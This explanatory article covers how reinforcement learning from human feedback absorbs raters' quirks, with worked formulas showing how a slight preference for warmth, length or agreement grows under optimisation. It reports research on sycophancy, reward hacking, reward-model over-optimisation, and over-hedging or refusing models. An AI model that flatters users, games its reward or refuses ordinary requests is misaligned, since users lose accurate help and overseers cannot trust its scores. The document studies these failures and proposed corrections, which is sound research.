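# How Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Learns the Quirks of Its Raters

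## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers show people two or more answers to the same prompt, train a second model to predict which one they will choose, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularizing the standard form, and lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the systems that relied on it by 2023. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good answer, let alone a formula for good answers. But length,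 layout, warmth, confidence and familiar words also affect their choices, so training can reinforce those preferences along with the intended ones.

### One choice, followed through training

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a cover letter needs a date. One answer reads, "Yes. Put it above the employer's address." The other reads, "Great question! Yes, put it above the employer's address. Good luck!" Both give the same advice, and the rater (anyone whose judgment of answers is used in training) clicks on the warmer one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early pipeline for training on such clicks, which OpenAI built to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT.

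In the first step of that pipeline, before any rating, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the OpenAI team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model is the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. For the cover-letter question, the base policy might produce the curt answer often and the warm one occasionally.

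Raters then compare answers. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers breaks down into K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer, with no record of why the rater preferred the winner. The rater may have liked the encouragement, found the curt answer rude, or chosen carelessly, and the record would be the same. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner, on an eight-point scale, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers still reduce this to a binary signal for training. The winner may also be a bad answer, because a rater who sees two wrong answers picks the less bad one.

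The developers then fit a reward model to the pairs. This is a language model with its last layer changed, so that it outputs a single number, the score, for any answer to any prompt. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the difference between them equals the log-odds of choosing A over B. Equal scores mean an even chance. If raters choose the warm answer 60 times in 100, the fitted difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the average of −log P(winner chosen over loser) across all the pairs. A single choice between two cover letters barely changes the parameters. But the same parameters score every answer to every prompt, so if warm answers win slightly more often over thousands of pairs, giving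 good wishes and exclamation marks a higher score makes the predictions more accurate, whatever the raters' reasons were.

The last step trains the policy against the reward model. In its plain form the objective is:

maximize  E[s(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The prompt is x, the answer is y, the policy is π, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy matches the base policy and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the base policy would rarely give. The number β is the optimization pressure, and a higher β means a smaller penalty for departing from the base policy. Ouyang and colleagues use β for the coefficient of the penalty, so their β is the inverse of this one. They added the penalty to limit over-optimization of the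 reward model, and for the final InstructGPT models they also mixed in some of GPT-3's original next-word training to preserve skills that RLHF was eroding.

Raters take no part in this last step. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for it, none with human labels. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. If raters preferred warmer cover letters, this step can therefore make answers about taxes or bereavement warmer too. The size of the effect depends on β, because the best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor proportional to e^(β × score).

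### Three gaps

The trained model's behavior can start to differ from what the developers want in three places. Casper and colleagues' survey divides RLHF's problems in much the same way, into those with the feedback, the reward model and the policy.

What raters judge can differ from what developers want. When training InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because it cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. Raters also miss things. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries overlooked more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. In another, raters judged from flat images whether a simulated robotic hand was grasping an object. The hand ended up between the viewer and the object, because that looks like grasping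 in a flat image. In all these cases, even a reward model that copied the raters perfectly would reward something other than what the developers wanted.

There is also a gap between raters' judgments and the reward model's. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time and those of familiar raters 72.4% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models did about as well as another rater would. But the test answers came from the same kinds of models as the training answers. A reward model can score well on such a test partly by tracking features that merely accompany better answers, so it may still misjudge an answer that has those features and no other merit. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a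 report on a recent open model, describes an attempt to narrow this gap. Its reward model writes out its reasoning, and an additional verifier lowers the reward model's training reward when it reaches the right preference by flawed logic.

Finally, the trained policy can differ from what the reward model favours, partly because the penalty is designed to limit how far training moves it. Training also covers only some prompts, and the policy's behaviour on the rest depends on how it generalizes. For example, InstructGPT sometimes accepted the false premise of a question, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to the training set having few such questions.

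*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines outer alignment as agreement between the training objective and what the programmers want. It defines inner alignment as agreement between that objective and the goal of a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Errors in the ratings or the reward model make the training objective wrong, so they count as outer alignment problems, although how well the term fits is disputed. A policy that strays from a sound objective has an inner alignment problem only if it has acquired a goal of its own; otherwise it has generalized badly.

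### Quirks and legitimate taste

A rater quirk is a regularity in raters' judgments that the developers did not intend to reward. This can be hard to identify in matters of style, because no developer's intentions about style are complete and style is a legitimate part of what preference training teaches. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style and of subtle tastes that are hard to quantify. In *GLM-5* (2026), the developers of a Chinese open model list "emotional intelligence" among their training objectives, want answers that come across as empathetic and natural, and use answers by human experts as anchors for style. For them, the warmer cover-letter answer may be the better one, but a developer who wants a terse assistant would count a rater's preference for it as a quirk.

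Writing the criteria down helps less than one might hope. OpenAI's instructions told InstructGPT's raters to reward epistemic humility, and the model then hedged too much. When asked a simple question, it would sometimes say there was no one answer and offer several, even where the context made one fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly to blame. Preference pairs are a poor way to convey how much of a trait raters want, because a rater who likes "Good luck!" at the end of one answer hasn't said whether every answer should end that way. Instructions also leave out many biases. Lambert lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment) among those that developers often wouldn't think to cover in their criteria.

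A workable test is whether the developers would endorse the regularity if they saw how strongly the trained model displays it. This test at least measures the right thing, though two people at the same company might answer differently.

### The raters behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers screened candidates by checking how often they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. They also graded the candidates' own replies to delicate prompts and asked them which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and a grade of 6 out of 7 on the written replies, though the final choice was subjective. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or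 Southeast Asia. They worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

Casper and colleagues see a clear selection effect here, since a team that hires for agreement with itself gets raters who share its judgments and presumably some of its blind spots. The screening did not obviously make the raters more consistent. To check the results, OpenAI hired a second group of contractors without the test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened group. Because of cost, usually only one contractor labelled each comparison, so most pairs had no second label that could reveal a disagreement.

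Ouyang and colleagues point out that the 73% agreement rate, though it looks low, matched the rate at which researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with one another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on continuing a text with a given sentiment and 46% of the time on summarization. Those figures are not directly comparable with the 73%, because random guessing would have given 25% in that study, compared with 50% in a choice between two answers. The same researchers warned that their models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that scores from the same pool of raters would not reveal this exploitation.

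### Human ratings in 2025 and 2026

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how developers have rebuilt InstructGPT's three-step recipe several times. By 2024, open recipes ran supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a maths answer is right or code passes its tests. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek built the training of its R1 model around these rewards. Several developers now train a set of specialist models and merge them into one.

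RLHF has a smaller, more specific role in these recipes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the primary stage, followed by a software engineering stage and finally RLHF, which is used to improve instruction-following, robustness and "overall interaction quality". For the successor model, NVIDIA trained a specialist "alignment teacher" primarily by RLHF, using newly collected preference data (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). Raters aren't needed to check arithmetic, but they are needed to judge tone, length and tact, and the model picks up their quirks from those judgments.

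AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, now do much of the scoring, but they can themselves be trained on human ratings. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is a generative reward model, which reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. NVIDIA trained it on human-annotated preferences from HelpSteer3, part of a dataset of user votes from Arena (a public site for comparing chatbots), and synthetic safety data, and rewarded it for reproducing the recorded rankings and helpfulness scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry reward models and are less prone to reward hacking, where a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. If the studies are right, such a judge stays closer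 to the raters' preferences on unfamiliar answers, but it does not correct biases that the raters put into the data.

Written rubrics, checklists that give an answer credit for each item it satisfies, are a more serious departure. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a study of automated feedback on essays, favors rubrics over RLHF, arguing that preference judgments are highly subjective and may induce reward hacking. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), experts write the items, and the strongest model tested met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks. An expert's bias can still get into a rubric, but a colleague can read the biased item and remove it. That advantage shrinks when a model writes the rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a rubric-writing model that earns reward when its rubric ranks the report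 that human annotators preferred above the one they rejected. If annotators prefer long reports, the model could learn to write a criterion about thoroughness that reflects this preference, though whether this happens is an open question.

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots disclose less, but enough to show that they still use human ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on many weighted signals at once: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. It adds that each of these signals "has its quirks". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude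 Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and tells users that chats they rate with a thumbs button may be used for training.

Lambert (2026) writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

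## How a slight preference among raters becomes a strong habit in the model

Whatever mix of human and AI ratings a developer uses, the policy trains against a score, and a small difference in score can change most of its answers. Suppose, as before, that raters choose the warmer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, so the warmer answer scores higher by ln 1.5, or 0.405. Weighting answers by e^(β × score) then multiplies the base policy's odds of a warm answer by 1.5^β. If 20% of base answers are warm, those odds start at 1 to 4. At β = 1 they become 1.5 to 4, so 27% of answers are warm. The share reaches 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10.

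Best-of-N has a similar effect without further training. The developer draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If the answers differ only in warmth, any warm answer outscores every curt one, so the result is curt only when all N draws are curt. The warm share is therefore 1 − 0.8^N, however small the preference, because the selection depends only on the order of the scores. The table compares the 60:40 preference with a 51:49 preference.

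| Method | Warm answers, raters split 60:40 | Warm answers, raters split 51:49 |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 20% | 20% |
| Training, β = 1 | 27% | 21% |
| Training, β = 5 | 65% | 23% |
| Training, β = 10 | 94% | 27% |
| Best of 4 | 59% | 59% |
| Best of 16 | 97% | 97% |

These figures assume that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, that training finds the best policy under the objective, and that warmth adds the same amount to every answer's score. They also assume that the answers are otherwise equal, which matters much more for best-of-N than for training. If quality varies in the same way among warm and curt answers, it raises the average weight of both groups by the same factor, so the training figures don't change. But if differences in quality make the scores vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a 60:40 preference makes only about a third of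 the best-of-16 answers warm.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the trained model. Without a KL penalty, a policy that maximizes the score gives the majority's favourite every time, even if the majority is 51%. Collapse can still happen with the penalty, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The penalty passes the base policy's biases on to the trained policy, and in some cases these push the split towards 100 to 0. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety, which makes each answer appear in proportion to e^score. In tests on two small models, this reduced their measure of the mismatch between the model and people's preferences by 29% and 41%. The fix is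 sensible when people differ in taste, such as over tea and coffee, but less useful against rater quirks, because a model that matched the raters in the example would be warm 60% of the time, three times as often as the base policy.

### The general condition

The example gives every warm answer the same advantage, which real reward models do not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens for any behaviour and any pattern of scores. Let g be 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't, and let s be the score. For a given prompt,

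share after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(βs)) / E[e^(βs)]

where both the covariance and the average E run over the base policy's answers. The denominator is always positive, so training raises the behaviour exactly when, under the base policy, the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponential of the score.

The proof starts from the best policy, which gives each answer its base probability times e^(βs), divided by E[e^(βs)] so that the probabilities add up to 1. The behaviour's new share is therefore E[g·e^(βs)] / E[e^(βs)]. Subtracting the old share, E[g], leaves a fraction with the same denominator and the numerator E[g·e^(βs)] − E[g]·E[e^(βs)], which is the covariance of g and e^(βs).

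For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of base answers that show the behaviour, m₁ is the average of e^(βs) among those answers, and m₀ is the average among the rest. In the warmth example at β = 5, with curt answers scoring zero, p(1 − p) is 0.16, m₁ is 7.59 and m₀ is 1. Dividing the covariance of 1.06 by the denominator of 2.32 gives the rise of about 45 percentage points, from 20% to 65%.

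Under weak pressure the condition becomes simpler. When β is small, e^(βs) is close to 1 + βs, and the change in the behaviour's share is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average score with the behaviour − average score without it)

The difference in brackets is the reward tilt. A little training therefore strengthens whatever scores better on average. For the warm answers, this approximation gives 26.5% at β = 1, compared with the exact figure of 27.3%. At β = 5 it gives 52%, well below the exact 65%.

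Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-N. The behaviour's share of answers changes by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of base answers that score no higher than a given answer. As N grows, nearly all the weight falls on the few highest-scoring answers, so the result depends on how common the behaviour is among them.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that stays confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. But this protection weakens as optimisation pressure rises. If only 1% of base answers were warm, the 60:40 preference would raise the share to 7% at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10.

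Strong pressure can also reverse the direction of the change, because a few very high scores can dominate an average of exponentials. A developer who checks only average scores would miss this. Suppose every answer that agrees with a mistaken user scores 1. Answers that correct the user score 0, except for one in a hundred that is superb and scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, so weak pressure increases it. Once β passes about 2.25, the superb corrections gain enough weight to push agreement below its starting level. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering answers can increase agreement under strong pressure even when the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

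### From raters' choices to scores

A reward tilt can come only from mixed pairs, in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias as the average log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the behaviour, taken over the mixed pairs that the base policy would produce. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the reward tilt. It is 0.405 when raters favour the answer with the behaviour 60:40 on every mixed pair.

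A kind of answer can win most comparisons and still become less common under weak training, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose nine in ten warm answers beat curt ones 60% of the time, while the tenth is so gushing that it loses 99% of the time. Warm answers still win 54% of mixed comparisons, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so very weak training would make the model slightly curter. Above β ≈ 0.1, the warm share rises because training nearly eliminates the gushing answers and makes the mildly warm ones more common. At β = 1, the warm share reaches 25%.

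Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single scale of scores can reproduce those choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' bias favours agreement but the fitted scores favour correction. They also prove that the scores tilt in the same direction as the raters' bias if that bias is large enough relative to the reward model's error. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a 60:40 bias is large enough if the reward model's predictions on mixed pairs are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average.

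Balancing the data between opposing views does not remove a bias towards agreement, because the bias follows each user's opinion. If two users hold opposite views on climate change and raters prefer the agreeable answer to each, a reward model trained on both preferences will favour agreement, even though the data leans towards neither side. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when users rate answers to their own prompts.

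### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They used SycophancyEval, an existing set of factual questions with users' opinions added. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says the answer is probably yes. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting the user. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

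The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, these reward models did not favour agreement, so the theory predicts that weak optimization against them would not increase sycophancy there. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, likewise concludes that RLHF does not always amplify sycophancy and that the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparison data.

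The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and ran best-of-N on ordinary answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts with a tilt towards agreement and decreased on those with a tilt towards correction. They used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to pick the winning answers, so the match is not very surprising, but it does show that a tilt measured on answers written to order carries over to another model's ordinary answers. They also compared that model with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The trained version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts, but this comparison involved only one pair of models.

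The tilt figures also have weaknesses. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in confidence, encouragement or length as well as in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the measured tilt may therefore be a preference for encouraging prose. At least one prompt, which asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, contains no error to correct. The experiments used reward models that were already trained, so they did not test whether biased human choices had caused the tilt.

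Other evidence is mixed. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that selecting answers with a newer public reward model amplified sycophancy but suppressed reward hacking. In the same study, fine-tuning models on selections of their own output made base models 19.8% more sycophantic on average, but had almost no net effect on models that had already been through RLHF. RLHF can apparently protect a model against one source of sycophancy while exposing it to another.

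### Reward over-optimization and Goodhart's law

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. Real reward models learn from limited data and make mistakes that the raters didn't. Training exploits those mistakes too, a problem called reward over-optimization that researchers had studied several years earlier.

Over-optimization is a case of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert traces that wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. The economist Charles Goodhart had written, more cautiously, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized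 policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what users want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The team used the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against these proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score roughly followed

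best-of-N: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × ln d)

The constant a describes the early gains and b the damage that accumulates later. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) under best-of-N. The team chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. A larger policy started from a higher gold score but peaked at about the same distance. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

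Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy's move towards answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. A milder version arises when informative answers also tend to be long, because the policy can then add length without adding information. Random errors in the proxy cannot fully explain the fall. If the errors are unrelated to quality and follow a bell curve, training partly selects answers that scored too high by chance, which slows the gains but doesn't reverse them. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned against extending their formulas to models that could.

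Later work found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it even in direct preference optimization and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, and correcting for length did not eliminate it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions and graded against written rubrics. The model's score on an independent test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its rubric score climbed to 72%. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model slows over-optimization, but each round brings a smaller gain.

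More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest improvement in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it followed that formula exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would make the improvement about 40% larger. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels, but they have not yet tested it with human raters.

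Not every flawed reward model produces a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest scorer does no harm. Errors become dangerous when they favour particular kinds of answer, because optimization then selects for those answers.

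All the experiments with a gold model treat its scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up therefore leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. If their gold model had given flattery higher scores, a more flattering policy would have counted as a real improvement. Rater quirks are part of this gap. In the warmth example, the reward model captures the raters' preferences without error, so there is no over-optimization of the kind Gao and colleagues measured, yet the warm share rises from 20% to 94%. More comparisons from the same raters would only give a more precise estimate of their 60:40 preference.

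### A penalty on agreement

Since better raters are hard to find, Shapira and colleagues propose to correct the score. Their aim is modest: training should leave a model no more likely to endorse a user's false belief than the base policy was. Many policies satisfy this condition, but only one of them is closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. Developers can reach it by training on

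s − λA,  where λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

A is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise, while m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βs) for endorsing and correcting answers. If training would reduce agreement without a penalty, λ is zero. For warmth in the opening example, the same formula gives a λ of 0.405, which cancels the tilt and holds the warm share at 20% at any level of pressure. Because the exact penalty varies from prompt to prompt, the researchers suggest using a single λ that holds agreement at its base level on average. They have not trained a model this way. They proved that the penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence, but how much helpfulness it would preserve is unknown.

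Similar penalties have worked in experiments. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect sycophancy inside a reward model. Subtracting the probe's output from the reward made several open models less sycophantic. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward with a separate, visible weight for each rubric item. The researchers fitted the weights to preferences that the AI model Gemma expressed when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy came out positive. When the researchers replaced that weight with a growing penalty, the rating of a text depended less and less on whether the user said they liked or disliked it.

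All these methods need a way to detect agreement, and optimization will exploit any weakness in it. Suppose that, in the warmth example, the detector misses one kind of warm answer that makes up a tenth of the warm answers, or 2% of all base answers. The penalty still restrains the other warm answers, but training multiplies the odds of the missed kind by 1.5^β. The total warm share reaches 29% at β = 5 and 62% at β = 10. Agreement is also harder to detect than warmth, because a model can endorse a belief by implication or by choosing which facts to mention. Shapira and colleagues note that such soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. Their penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer needs a reliable way to tell which users are mistaken. If the system judges a correct user to be wrong, it will penalize the model for agreeing with that user.

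## Long answers, lists and emojis

Length is the easiest of these features to study because a program can measure it by counting words. By 2020, researchers had noticed that models write longer answers after RLHF, but most dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues asked how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length alone.

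The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference pairs. In the first, WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions. In the second, Stack, upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange determined which technical answer was preferred. The third, RLCD, used no raters because a model had been instructed to write both good and bad replies. After training, the average answer had grown from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230 for WebGPT, from 203 to 257 for Stack, and from 59 to 94 for RLCD.

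The researchers then sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each band. If training had improved the writing, new answers should outscore old ones of the same length. On WebGPT, only 2% of the rise in the average score remained when answers of similar length were compared. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the original answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow. The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before training were as long as those produced afterward. A run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers closer to their old length, gave 15%.

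Next, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

score = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The score peaks when an answer reaches a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Another method involved no training and kept the longest of eight answers from the base policy. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared the results with ordinary answers from the base policy.

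| Win rate against the base policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reward model's score | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Even if the simulated annotators favour long answers, that can't fully explain why training on length worked. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers produced an average of 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Rewarding length can therefore improve answers as a side effect. But training on scores from reward models, which had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons, worked only about as well as training on a word count.

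The raters had only a mild preference for longer answers. Always choosing the longer one would have matched 55.7% of the WebGPT labels. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with their length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the way reward models learn. On most training pairs, the model never became confident about which answer had won. When it was confident, it mostly favored the longer answer, and this was also true of most of its confident mistakes. Removing the length imbalance from the data did not always help. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

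These models were small, and the WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of choices correctly. More recent evidence comes from many more human votes.

### How much length is worth in votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, is the site whose votes helped to train the NVIDIA judge described earlier. A user types a prompt, reads two answers from unnamed chatbots and votes for one. The site ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with a single strength for each chatbot. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running the site, introduced "style control", which adds terms for length and markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists):

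log-odds that A beats B = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z terms compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. Each term is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference in length gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

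The regression estimates the strengths and the γ coefficients together. Because every chatbot has its own strength, the coefficient for length reflects how votes between the same two chatbots shift when one writes more than usual. The strengths then estimate how the chatbots would compare if their answers matched in length and layout.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling divides each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes between equally strong chatbots. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent advantage of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, repeated the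 analysis with added terms for emojis and tone and found a coefficient of 0.238 for length.

A 56:44 preference is weaker than the 60:40 example in the previous section, but training can amplify it in the same way. If a fifth of the base policy's answers had this advantage, their share would reach 46% at β = 5 and 75% at β = 10.

With style control, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from sixth to eleventh and xAI's Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* had already examined individual contests and found that GPT-4o-mini often used lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused too many requests. Refusals are usually short, but they lose because the user wanted help. The regression has no term for refusals, so it may attribute some of those losses to length.

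LMSYS raises a similar problem with reasoning questions, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Both problems would make 0.249 an overestimate of how much users like length itself. Only an experiment could settle this, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials. The effect also varies with the task. Arena went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry rankings for web search in August 2025 after noticing that style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

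AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers, has a similar correction. Its length-controlled version fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices and predicts how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. It handles length differently from the Arena, dividing the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences and then flattening extreme values, so a gap of 20 tokens counts the same between two short answers as between two long ones. It also makes no adjustment for bold text or lists.

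### Bold text, lists and emojis

Layout affected Arena votes much less than length did, but reward models can give it far more weight. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first compared winning and losing answers in existing datasets. In nearly 50,000 votes by Arena users, 7.6% of winning answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of losing ones. For lists, the figures were 39% and 32%. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, 43% of winning answers and 17% of losing ones contained bold text, while 62% of winners and 50% of losers contained lists.

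Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has the same format preferences as people, though usually stronger, and that it also favors emojis and links, which people don't. The human and GPT-4 datasets contained different prompts and answers, which may explain some of the difference. LMArena's 2025 regression supports the finding about people and emojis. Adding emojis made almost no difference to votes (a coefficient of −0.004) once length, layout and tone were taken into account.

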